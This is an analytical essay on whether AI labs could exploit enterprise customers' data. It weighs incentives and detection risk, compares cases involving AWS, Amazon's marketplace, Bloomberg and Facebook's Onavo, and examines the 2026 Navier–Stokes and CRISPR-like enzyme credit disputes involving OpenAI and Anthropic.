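Competition is the other main limit. If several labs have equally good models, or open-weight models are close behind, no lab can force customers to hand over data. Customers can also use private clouds or "unlinkable inference", an emerging method that aims to stop a provider from connecting requests to one another. The evidence on competition is mixed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held almost 90% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Brookings. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that by July 2026 open-weight models made up 29% of the traffic through a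 service that connects customers to many models, run by the software company Vercel.

### The labs' moves into customers' markets

The labs have financial reasons to sell more than access to models. Customers can often switch between models because they are similar, which holds down profit margins, and the cost of building them keeps rising. In March 2026, Brookings put OpenAI's planned spending at $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, against annual revenue of about $20 billion. Finished applications could bring higher margins. When Anthropic released its legal and financial tools that February, shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised software to the same professions, fell sharply. Brookings thought investors had probably overreacted, since most law firms would still want an outside company to take responsibility for the software they rely on.

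In the life sciences, an AI lab can come close to its customers' own business. In April 2026, Anthropic paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up that builds AI tools for planning and designing drugs. On June 30 it released Claude Science, a set of research tools, and announced its own drug-discovery programme, according to *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026). OpenAI has built a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, whose early users include the drugmakers Amgen and Moderna.

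Anthropic's customers include drug companies. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* quotes a Bristol Myers Squibb executive on using Claude to "unlock decades of siloed knowledge for every employee", and Genentech describes using Claude in its laboratory work. These companies are using Claude on the sort of material that would interest another drug developer.

So far the overlap is small. Anthropic says its programme will cover only early research, before human trials, on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. It hasn't said what it would do with a promising drug. Buntz concludes that Anthropic is trying to look like a drug developer to win over the industry, more than it is becoming one. According to EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions*, Anthropic could become a competitor, but it is far too early to say.

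Anthropic's stated reasons for developing drugs itself also suggest an alternative to exploiting customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that the company expects first-hand experience of drug development to help it build better models and tools. The company evidently wants expert knowledge and is spending its own money to get it. Claude Science runs on a laboratory's own computers and sends Claude only what each step of an analysis needs, which exposes less data than uploading whole datasets would.

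Still, labs may not be able to buy or generate all the data they want. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from finance, biotech and energy companies to build superhuman AI in those fields, and that many such companies don't trust them with it. This is strong evidence that the labs have a motive to use customers' data. It also shows that they meet resistance when they want more data, which would be odd if they were freely using the data they already hold.

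### The warnings from Nadella and Karp

The best-known argument that customers are giving away too much is "The Reverse Information Paradox", which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published on July 12, 2026. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) quotes it at length. The original paradox comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1962 that the seller of information bears a risk, because a buyer can't judge what the information is worth without seeing it and has no need to pay after seeing it.

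Nadella argues that with AI, the risk falls on the buyer. A company has to reveal what it knows to get good results from a model, so "you essentially pay for intelligence twice", first with money, then with knowledge. The knowledge leaks through what he calls "exhaust", which includes prompts, agents' tool use and especially people's corrections. If an insurance underwriter repeatedly tells a model that it has priced flood risk too low for a certain type of warehouse, the corrections gradually reveal how the underwriter thinks. Nadella also objects that labs learn from customers' use of their models but restrict customers from training their own models on a lab's outputs, a practice called distillation.

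He is right about how much customers reveal. But a lab gains from that information only if it keeps and uses it, and both labs' standard business terms forbid them to train on it. PPC Land notes that the post cites no research on the effect and doesn't measure it.

Nadella advises companies to build private "learning environments" in the cloud, with software that lets them switch between models. As Nolan points out, Microsoft sells both the cloud services and the software, so it could profit from this advice. But Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nadella's warning could hurt those investments.

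Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, went further in a CNBC interview on July 1. He said that businesses were "livid" at paying for AI that created no value while the labs were "stealing" their "weights and alpha", according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data*. "Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over the market. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reports that Karp was relaying what he said chief executives had told him in private. This is weak evidence of theft. Palantir's shares rose about 9% that day.

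Palantir sells a platform, Foundry, that it says lets companies use any model without exposing their secrets. A company that took Karp's advice would still have to trust Palantir, whose engineers also work inside customers' businesses. Microsoft, too, stores much of its customers' most sensitive material.

### Denials and reputation

Anthropic's Syed Mohiuddin has denied that the company wants to take over its customers' markets, and pointed out that Claude Code "didn't kill Replit and Cursor", two coding apps that have continued to grow (Semafor). His remarks address the fear of being driven out of business, but not how Anthropic decides what to build.

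The best argument for believing the denials is that misuse would be very bad for business. Each lab sells to banks, law firms and drugmakers that compete with one another, and one proven case could alarm all of them. These customers react strongly to much less. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an industry adviser described an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. OpenAI soon advertised that it still offered zero retention. Some companies have reportedly limited their use of advanced models over privacy (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*). PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the marketing-software company HubSpot withdrew new data terms four days after publishing them, because customers had questioned how it would use their data for AI.

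But customers could object in the Anthropic and HubSpot cases because the companies had announced the changes. They wouldn't know to object to covert misuse. Dinneen and Vagle argue that reputation may not be enough to deter a lab that expects to escape detection, or one with so much market power that customers have nowhere else to go. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing start-up Antithesis, told Semafor that sending a company's intellectual property to a possible rival is "very uncomfortable". He also said he isn't scared of Anthropic and loves Fable 5.

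### When misuse would pay

A simple calculation shows how much this argument depends on detection. Let *G* be what a lab would gain from misusing customers' data, *p* the probability that someone exposes it, and *L* what exposure would cost the lab in lost business, damages and fines. On average, misuse pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*

or, equivalently, when *p* is less than *G*/*L*. Suppose the gain is $200 million and the loss would be $5 billion. These figures are only illustrative. The threshold is then 200/5,000, or 4%, so a lab that put its chance of exposure at 3% would expect to come out ahead. If exposure also wiped out the gain, the threshold would be *G*/(*G* + *L*), or about 3.8%, which is hardly different.

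| Gain (*G*) | Loss if exposed (*L*) | Misuse pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $5 billion | 0.012% |
| $200 million | $5 billion | 4% |
| $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |
| $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% |

The first row uses the highest estimate for copying 300 tasks from one customer. Even with a one-in-8,000 chance of exposure, the copying would not be worth the risk. So a single customer's ordinary work is fairly safe from a lab that calculates this way, unless the work contains something unusually valuable. A lab would be much more tempted to use its customers' knowledge to enter a whole industry.

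An estimate of what a provider would gain by misusing customers' data should include only what it couldn't get legitimately. If a provider could learn nearly as much by hiring twenty experienced lawyers, misusing law firms' data would bring it little extra.

The chance of exposure depends mostly on how many people know. A secret training programme would create records and involve engineers and managers, any of whom might leave or talk to a journalist. The risk also builds up over time. If the chance is 1% a year and each year is independent, it reaches 4.9% after five years, which is above the 4% threshold. Tamper-proof access logs, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers would make exposure more likely. But a planner who glances at a usage table and suggests a new product leaves almost no trace, and colleagues who found out might see nothing wrong.

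How much a provider would lose if caught misusing customers' data depends on how easily customers can leave and how bad the conduct looks. Good open-weight models and software that makes switching easy increase the loss, while a large lead over other labs reduces it. A lab caught training on a bank's confidential files would have no defence, whereas one caught writing benchmarks from customers' corrections could argue that its contract allowed it. Reputation therefore deters blatant misuse much better than conduct that a contract arguably allows, which is less likely to be exposed and would do the provider less damage if it were.

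The calculation also treats a lab as one decision-maker. A product manager who quietly consults customers' data might earn a promotion and bear almost none of a $5 billion loss. The employee who makes $300,000 from a merger cares about dismissal and prison, not the lab's future sales. For them, access controls and the threat of personal punishment matter more than the company's reputation.

Widespread suspicion weakens the deterrent too. *L* is the difference between what a lab would earn if customers trusted it and what it would earn after being exposed. If many customers already assume that labs exploit their data, and have either left or decided to put up with it, a lab gains less by being honest and has less to lose if it is caught.

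## Earlier cases: cloud, marketplace and data companies

Whether misusing customers' data benefits a company depends on how likely exposure is and how much harm it would do to the company, and nobody has those figures for AI labs. The cases of Amazon, Bloomberg and Facebook provide some evidence. Each held data about companies that it competed with or wrote about, and outsiders later learned something about how its staff used that data.

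### Amazon Web Services

The closest precedent for an AI provider is a cloud company, which rents out computers and storage. Amazon launched its cloud business, AWS, in 2006. AWS customers have included Netflix, which competes with Amazon in video, and Target, which competes with it in retail. In a 2020 report on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee concluded that Amazon had a conflict of interest and "the incentive and ability to exploit" it.

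AWS holds its customers' files, databases and code. Customers can encrypt this content, and many keep the keys in AWS's key-management service. Engineers told the subcommittee they worried that AWS employees could obtain the keys and read a customer's code and transactions. Amazon replied that its policies forbid this and that nobody, including its staff, can retrieve the keys in readable form. The House report cites no instance of anyone doing so.

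AWS also collects usage data, which encryption doesn't hide. It can see how much storage and computing power a customer needs, how big its databases are, how many requests they receive each second, and which components its software uses. For example, one industry expert told the subcommittee that if Netflix releases five films one weekend and traffic to five new files jumps, AWS can tell how the films are doing without viewing them.

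The allegations against AWS mostly concern usage data. Software vendors and investors said that AWS used it to find out which outside companies' programs were popular, then sold its own versions. They most often cited Elasticsearch, a search tool whose maker, Elastic, had published the code under an open-source licence. Press reports cited by the subcommittee said that within a year Amazon was earning more from its version than Elastic was from the original. But the code was public and many people outside Amazon knew the tool was popular, so Amazon may not have needed private data to copy it.

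The other allegations are harder to assess. A start-up that had received free AWS credits said Amazon released a replica of its product within a few years, but during partnership talks the start-up had explained to Amazon how the product worked. Another company "had evidence" that AWS shared data with other parts of Amazon, but the House report doesn't describe that evidence. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, quotes an anonymous person who claimed to have worked on an AWS team that watched which hosted products were gaining customers, built competing ones and then approached the same customers.

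Amazon's guidance for its sales staff said that its consumer business had no access to AWS customers' data. The subcommittee asked whether Amazon had ever used customers' usage data to guide its investments. Amazon answered that it used data on individual customers to "provide or improve" AWS services and to build its relationship with each customer, and that the data might influence its spending on infrastructure such as data centres. The subcommittee pointed out that these uses could include building a product that competed with the customer.

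The evidence that AWS exploited usage data is suggestive but weak. Most of the witnesses were anonymous, some had commercial grievances, and the House report doesn't cite an internal document that shows the practice. Data Center Dynamics concluded that the subcommittee had found no definitive proof either way. GeekWire noted that Amazon disputed many of the report's claims. The clearest change was that several software companies, including Confluent and Redis Labs, tightened their open-source licences to make it harder for cloud companies to copy their software.

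### Amazon's marketplace

The case against Amazon's shopping site is stronger because former employees described what they had done, and some internal documents became public. Amazon sells its own goods there alongside those of independent sellers, and it can see those sellers' sales, stock levels, suppliers and planned promotions. Its Seller Data Protection Policy, in place since 2014, forbids its retail staff from using non-public data about a specific seller to compete with that seller. In July 2019 an Amazon lawyer told Congress that the company didn't use sellers' individual data when deciding which own-brand products to launch.

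The House report includes several accounts that contradict the lawyer. That same month, a former employee told The Capitol Forum, a news service, that looking through sellers' data for the best products "was my job". In April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon staff had studied sales data on Fortem, a small seller of car boot organisers, before Amazon launched its own. The subcommittee also found a 2013 internal message about a best-selling owl necklace, which suggested finding out how much it would cost to make.

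Some employees may have used private data for personal gain. A person who joined the marketplace team in 2010 told the subcommittee that ten or more colleagues had run their own shops on the site and used the data to decide what to sell. The person called the data "a candy shop" and said nobody enforced the rule against taking it.

Amazon sometimes asks sellers for receipts to prove that their goods are genuine. One seller complained that Amazon sometimes rejected receipts with the prices blacked out, so a check against counterfeits also showed Amazon who supplied the seller and at what price. AI providers similarly keep customers' text to monitor for abuse, and that text can be commercially useful whatever the reason for keeping it.

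Amazon's policy was also narrower than it sounded. It covered data about a specific seller but not "aggregate" data, and Amazon decided what counted as aggregate. According to The Wall Street Journal, Fortem made 99.95% of sales in its category, and Amazon treated the category's figures as aggregate because the share wasn't 100%. Anyone who saw the category's total sales therefore knew Fortem's almost exactly. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, confirmed to Congress that Amazon's own brands could use aggregate data on a product with only two or three sellers.

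Bezos also said he couldn't guarantee that nobody had ever broken the policy. In October 2020 Amazon reported on its internal inquiry into the two products in the newspaper's story. It said that only one former employee had looked at the data, which were aggregate, and that the employee had followed the policy. In a later letter about Amazon's conduct, the House Judiciary Committee recorded that the company's lawyers had found no evidence of staff "regularly and intentionally" misusing sellers' data. Given how Amazon defined aggregate data, these statements and the newspaper's account could both be true.

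Amazon defended itself much as AI labs do now. Retail Dive reported that Amazon called its interests and its sellers' "well aligned" because it earned money from them. The subcommittee replied that this depended on the product. In books, for example, Amazon made 74% of the sales itself.

European regulators went further than Congress. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Amazon in July 2019, according to its notice *Antitrust* (2022). In November 2020 it took the preliminary view that Amazon shouldn't use independent sellers' data to calibrate its retail decisions, because this distorted competition (summarised by SCL, a technology law society, in *European Commission consults on Amazon commitments on marketplace seller data* (2022)). Amazon settled the case in December 2022 with legally binding commitments, including one not to use non-public seller data for its retail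 business. This promise was broader than Amazon's own policy.

The commitment applies to Amazon's algorithms as well as its employees, according to RTTNews' *EC Accepts Amazon's Commitments On E-Commerce Marketplace* (2022). Software made many of Amazon's retail decisions, and a rule for employees alone would not have covered them. The commitments apply to every Amazon marketplace in the European Economic Area, according to the Commission's text, republished by the documentation centre CDE Almería. The Commission imposed no fine and made no final finding that Amazon had broken the law. Dinneen and Vagle, who call the case their replacement scenario "in miniature", warn that companies often carry out such commitments only in part. The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted earlier in 2022, contains a similar ban.

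### Bloomberg's terminals

Bloomberg rents financial data terminals to banks and employs journalists who write about many of those banks. In 2013 the terminals had about 315,000 subscribers, and Bloomberg's reporters could see when each had last logged in, according to TheBlaze (2013). They could also see the questions each user had asked the help desk and the commands the user had entered most often in the past week, Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported. They couldn't see anyone's trades. Bloomberg compared part of this access to knowing how often someone used Microsoft Word rather than Excel.

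A Bloomberg reporter trying to find out whether an employee had left Goldman Sachs noticed that the employee hadn't logged in for weeks, and mentioned this to the bank's managers. Goldman complained in April 2013, and Bloomberg soon limited its reporters to the information that customers can see.

The editor-in-chief, Matthew Winkler, apologised in May after the New York Post reported the complaint. He called the access "inexcusable" (CJR, *Audit Notes*, 2013) and said the practice was "almost as old as Bloomberg News" (Silicon UK, *Bloomberg Apologises Over ‘Inexcusable’ Access To Client Information*). The Federal Reserve looked into whether reporters had tracked its officials, and the New York Attorney General's office questioned the company, Poynter reported. Bloomberg admitted that its reporters had this access, so the basic facts are firmer than in either Amazon case.

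### Facebook and Onavo

Facebook monitored its rivals through an app that promised privacy. In October 2013 it bought Onavo, which made a free virtual private network, an app that sends a phone's internet traffic through the company's servers to protect it. This let Onavo see which other apps people used and for how long. Facebook got this information from its rivals' users, and the rivals themselves had never given Onavo any data.

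In December 2018 a UK parliamentary committee published about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents. *Documents show Facebook used user data as competitive weapon* (Kirka, Bajak and Ortutay, 2018) described them as the clearest evidence yet of such conduct. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, said that Onavo's data had helped Facebook decide which companies to buy and which to treat as threats (CircleID, 2018). Charts among the documents tracked the growth of the messaging app WhatsApp. According to BuzzFeed News, the data had shown that WhatsApp could become a "Facebook killer". Facebook bought the app for $19 billion in February 2014.

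Facebook replied that the documents were selective and lacked context, according to ITPro's *Published Facebook documents expose data sharing agreements, Android firmware exploits*. The charts are still strong evidence that Facebook used Onavo to monitor WhatsApp, though it might have bought WhatsApp without that data. Advertisers have since alleged in a lawsuit that Onavo's team also intercepted encrypted data on what people did inside Snapchat, YouTube and Amazon's app (*Klein v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2023).

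An Australian court later ordered two Facebook subsidiaries to pay A$10 million each in a case brought by the ACCC, the competition and consumer regulator. The subsidiaries had promised in Onavo's app store listings to keep people's data safe, without adequately disclosing that Facebook would use it commercially. The data Facebook received was anonymised and aggregated. The court dismissed the case against the parent company after settlement talks. Onavo's service had already closed in May 2019.

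In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged Facebook's purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram but lost in November 2025, and the company, now called Meta, kept WhatsApp. The judge found that the FTC hadn't proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the company could see | Evidence of misuse | How it came out | Result |
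|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Usage data, plus any stored content it could decrypt | Weak: mostly anonymous claims | Vendors, customers and a purported former employee | Critical House report; tighter software licences |
| Amazon marketplace | Sellers' sales, stock, suppliers and plans | Strong, though Amazon disputes it | Former employees, journalists, then regulators | Binding EU commitments; no fine |
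| Bloomberg | Logins, commands and help-desk questions | Admitted by the company | A reporter's remark to a customer | Reporters lost their special access |
| Onavo | Apps people used and for how long | Strong: internal charts | Documents released by Parliament | A$20 million in penalties for misleading listings |

Metadata alone often revealed useful information. Bloomberg's reporters learned something from a login date, and Facebook tracked WhatsApp's use without reading any messages. The unproven claims about AWS also concern usage data. Amazon's marketplace is a weaker example, because sales figures and suppliers' names are business records that any seller would want to protect. Removing people's names from Onavo's data didn't protect WhatsApp, because Facebook wanted to know about the app, not about particular users. De-identifying AI traffic could fail to protect enterprise customers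 for the same reason.

The evidence that companies ignored their own rules is weaker. Former employees say this happened at Amazon's marketplace, but Bloomberg had long allowed its reporters' access, and Onavo collected the data that Facebook wanted. Even at Amazon, the company's inquiry found that the employee had followed the policy. Rules with convenient definitions may therefore be a more common problem than rule-breaking. How well an AI provider's rule protects customers would depend largely on how many of them a figure must cover before the provider calls it aggregate. Anthropic's research tool discards clusters with too few accounts, which is a better safeguard than Amazon's if the minimum is high enough.

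Customers rarely discovered the misuse themselves. Amazon's sellers had long suspected it, but the most detailed evidence came from former staff and journalists. Goldman complained about Bloomberg only after a Bloomberg reporter revealed what she knew. The AWS allegations came partly from customers and remain the least well supported.

Exposure also took years. Bloomberg's practice lasted about two decades. In the House report's account of Amazon, the first press reports came nine years after the earliest conduct that a former employee described. Facebook had owned Onavo for five years when the UK documents appeared. We can't use these delays to estimate how likely exposure is, because the cases include only misuse that was discovered.

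The known penalties were small too. The Australian penalties came to less than a thousandth of what Facebook paid for WhatsApp, and Amazon paid no fine to settle the European case. For exposure to cost an AI lab billions, as in the earlier calculation, most of the loss would probably have to come from customers leaving. An AI lab's customers may find it easier to leave than Amazon's sellers did, since many of those sellers had no comparable marketplace to move to.

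### How AI differs

A company's prompts often contain the reasons for its decisions, which sales figures don't show. Amazon could see that a seller's car organiser was popular. If the seller had asked an AI model to compare three factories, choose a price and list the product's faults, the provider would also have the seller's costs, rejected options and plans for the next version. Dinneen and Vagle similarly argue that law firms' use of AI can reveal their legal strategies as well as their documents.

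Encryption also protects AI customers less than it protects cloud storage customers. Walmart warned its suppliers against using AWS because it feared that Amazon would see its data. Amazon responded in guidance for its sales staff that it was reasonable for Walmart to ask suppliers to encrypt the data. Encryption works for stored files, but a model has to process a prompt in readable form.

A model could also absorb the information. Bloomberg could switch off its reporters' access, and Amazon can close a database to its retail staff, but if a lab trained a model on a customer's files, deleting the files wouldn't remove what the model had learned. Researchers have made some progress on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove specific information from a trained model, but Dinneen and Vagle write that this is still far harder than deleting a database record. A court could order the lab to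 destroy the whole model. They think most judges would find this disproportionate, though a court might make the lab pay royalties instead.

The contrast with the older cases isn't complete, because people can't unlearn things on command either. An Amazon buyer who had studied a seller's best products would still remember them after losing access to the data. An AI customer on business terms who hasn't agreed to training faces the unlearning problem only if the lab breaks its contract. Amazon's sellers had less to rely on, since Amazon had adopted its 2014 policy voluntarily.

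### Why companies still use rivals' clouds

Many companies have decided that the risk is acceptable. Netflix was still running on AWS when the House subcommittee published its report. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) puts the cloud computing market at $944 billion, compared with $37 billion in business spending on access to AI models in 2025. Cloud companies have stored other businesses' secrets for about 20 years, and even a long congressional investigation produced no proven case of AWS reading a competitor's stored content. This is a good reason to doubt that providers will inevitably misuse customers' data whenever they have the opportunity.

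But customers may stay with a provider they don't trust. Most cloud customers don't compete with Amazon, so the size of the market is little evidence of whether those that do compete with it trust it. Leaving can also be expensive. In 2018 the messaging company Slack committed to spending at least $50 million a year on AWS for five years, and AWS charges customers to move their data to another cloud. One company told the House subcommittee that it had looked at other providers but had relied on AWS for so long that it "couldn't just flip a switch". Some companies did react. Walmart issued its warning, and a software developer said it had felt pressure to move its whole product to Microsoft's cloud because a client was worried about Amazon.

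OpenAI and Anthropic rely on large cloud companies, and in doing so have accepted a risk much like the one they ask their own customers to take. In a 2025 study of their partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the FTC noted that all three cloud companies develop their own AI models. It warned that these companies could gain access to sensitive information, including how the labs develop their models, how much revenue they earn and how much their customers use the models. However, the cloud companies have invested billions in the labs and so have a reason to want them to succeed, which an AI lab usually doesn't have with an ordinary customer.

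## Two disputed discoveries in 2026 and the problem of tracing influence

In the older cases, former employees, journalists or internal documents eventually revealed what a company had done with the data it held. No such evidence has emerged in two disputes from 2026. In each, an AI lab announced a scientific result close to work that outside researchers had already typed into the lab's model. OpenAI solved a famous problem about fluids while two mathematicians who used its coding tool were working on a closely related one. Anthropic announced a discovery in biology that one researcher said matched unpublished work from Copenhagen.

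### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth. If they don't, a fluid can start smoothly and then "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Of the official problem's four versions, A and B require a proof that blow-up never happens, while C and D require an example of blow-up and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

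Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed an unusual way to look for such an example. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blew up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the force they needed was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions.

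Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent almost a year trying to make the force smooth. They worked together privately, not on behalf of their employers, and used both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster said they put all their drafts into Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to August 15. A week later they had a proof for the Euler equations and had checked it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. They then began rewriting the machine-written proof so that people could read it.

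News of their work spread in garbled form. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace a rumour that Anthropic had solved a Millennium Prize problem. In a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), he wrote that none of the OpenAI employees who had repeated the rumour could trace it to anyone outside OpenAI.

OpenAI heard rumours on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training an unusually capable internal model since August 28, and the rumours prompted it to try the model on all the open prize problems. Staff gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a blow-up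 that needed no outside force.

OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. One group of about 10,000 agents proved versions C and D on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

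Buckmaster wrote to OpenAI on September 3 and spoke to its staff twice on September 6. By his account, OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result and crediting its model. He says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, didn't want Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority. Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms.

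Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He and Alpöge published their results just before midnight on September 7, sooner than they had planned, and OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster wrote in a statement accompanying the results that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." After reading OpenAI's announcement, however, he took the August 28 date as an admission that OpenAI had used training data from after the pair's breakthrough, and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data "to try to scoop their customer". But August 28 is when training began, and a model can learn entirely from text collected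 months before its training starts, so the date doesn't show whether OpenAI had the August drafts in its training data.

### How alike the proofs were

Much of the suspicion comes from how closely OpenAI's method resembled the pair's. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different". Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than like their published work. If that other proof was also among the drafts in Codex, the likeness is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's agents couldn't have found it online.

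There is a good innocent explanation. Both groups relied heavily on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Quanta Magazine points out. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the problem with a smooth force. But the prize's rules describe that approach, and OpenAI says it tried every version. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who had read the pair's papers before they came out, saw no reason in principle why their method couldn't reach Navier–Stokes. Others were working on similar questions. Within three hours of Buckmaster's announcement, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and her colleagues said they had found a singularity, or blow-up, in the Euler equations by a different approach, without an outside force.

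OpenAI acknowledges one outside influence, the rumour. A lab that believes someone has solved a problem will think it solvable, and may decide to spend millions of dollars on it. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Kevin Bryan, an economist who defended OpenAI, wrote that the company had its AI pursue a path based partly on rumours of a promising strategy, and that it was unfair to insinuate that OpenAI had trained on the pair's prompts. His post gave no source, and OpenAI's own account doesn't mention a rumoured strategy. Whether or not the rumours included one, promises about customer data would not have stopped OpenAI from acting on them.

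### OpenAI's two statements

In its September 8 announcement, OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

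The next evening OpenAI gave The New York Times a much firmer statement, saying it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training". Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement.

The two statements don't contradict each other, because the second covers much less:

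| | September 8 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| Which products | Any OpenAI product | Codex |
| Period | No limit given | The previous two months |
| Could it have influenced the model? | Unlikely, but possible | Impossible |

The denial goes back only two months from September 9, to early July, so it covers the August breakthrough, which matters most, but not the earlier months of the project. OpenAI may have established a useful fact overnight, such as the cutoff date for the model's training data. But the quoted statement gives no reason, so Buckmaster had to take OpenAI's word for it.

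Influence is hard to trace partly because a phrase such as "helped improve our models" could describe many things. A lab might train on a draft word for word, or only count how often users accepted Codex's suggestions. Willison asks how likely it is that, if he partly solved a prize problem with ChatGPT's help, his work would influence a later model that then helped somebody else finish first. OpenAI's public explanations don't give him enough information to answer.

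### Which terms covered the drafts

Outsiders don't know which of OpenAI's terms covered Buckmaster's Codex account, or whether he had switched training off. By default, OpenAI trains on data from personal accounts but not from business or API accounts. Buckmaster paid for the tools from his research funds, which he could have used to buy either kind of account.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that Codex also has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on "full environments", and that changing the settings in ChatGPT doesn't affect it. A researcher could turn off training in ChatGPT and wrongly assume that the choice applied to everything in Codex.

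The missing detail affects how serious the worst case would be. If the pair's drafts had entered training through a personal account with training switched on, OpenAI would have done something its terms allow, even if it looked bad. If the drafts had come from a business account, OpenAI would have broken a promise, unless the customer had agreed to share them.

### A similar complaint from Dresden

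Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had already asked OpenAI much the same question. On August 1, the company announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems. For one of them, Astra constructed the first "non-sofic" group, an algebraic structure that arrangements of finite sets can't approximate. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related mathematics with ChatGPT. Thom asked whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the model could access them while it worked on the proof.

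Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, replied in one line that this had not happened, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). When OpenAI published a more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes five weeks later, Thom concluded that Sellke had addressed only direct access and called his answer dishonest. Thom had switched off training on June 29, but that didn't settle what had happened to his older chats.

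Thom's evidence is of the same kind as Buckmaster's. Most specialists preferred methods based on quantum games, but Astra used the less popular approach that Thom had developed with Gábor Kun. Thom and Kun had published their approach, however, so Astra could have learned it legitimately. Thom doesn't claim to have proof that OpenAI used his chats. He wants the company to explain the basis for its denial, including which settings applied to his account and which datasets were used to train the model.

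He also disputes that removing names solves the problem. The idea is usually the only thing worth taking from a mathematician's chat, and The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes him as writing that de-identification "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea".

### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its biology lab had used about 950 Claude AI agents to find an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. The agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Anthropic described the find as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did.

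Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

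The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic said Claude was not trained on user transcripts and the biology team could not access them. This answer is clearer than OpenAI's first statement and goes further than Anthropic's terms for individuals, which allow some training on chats. It doesn't necessarily cover the summaries that a system such as Clio makes from transcripts, though there is no evidence that the biology team used any.

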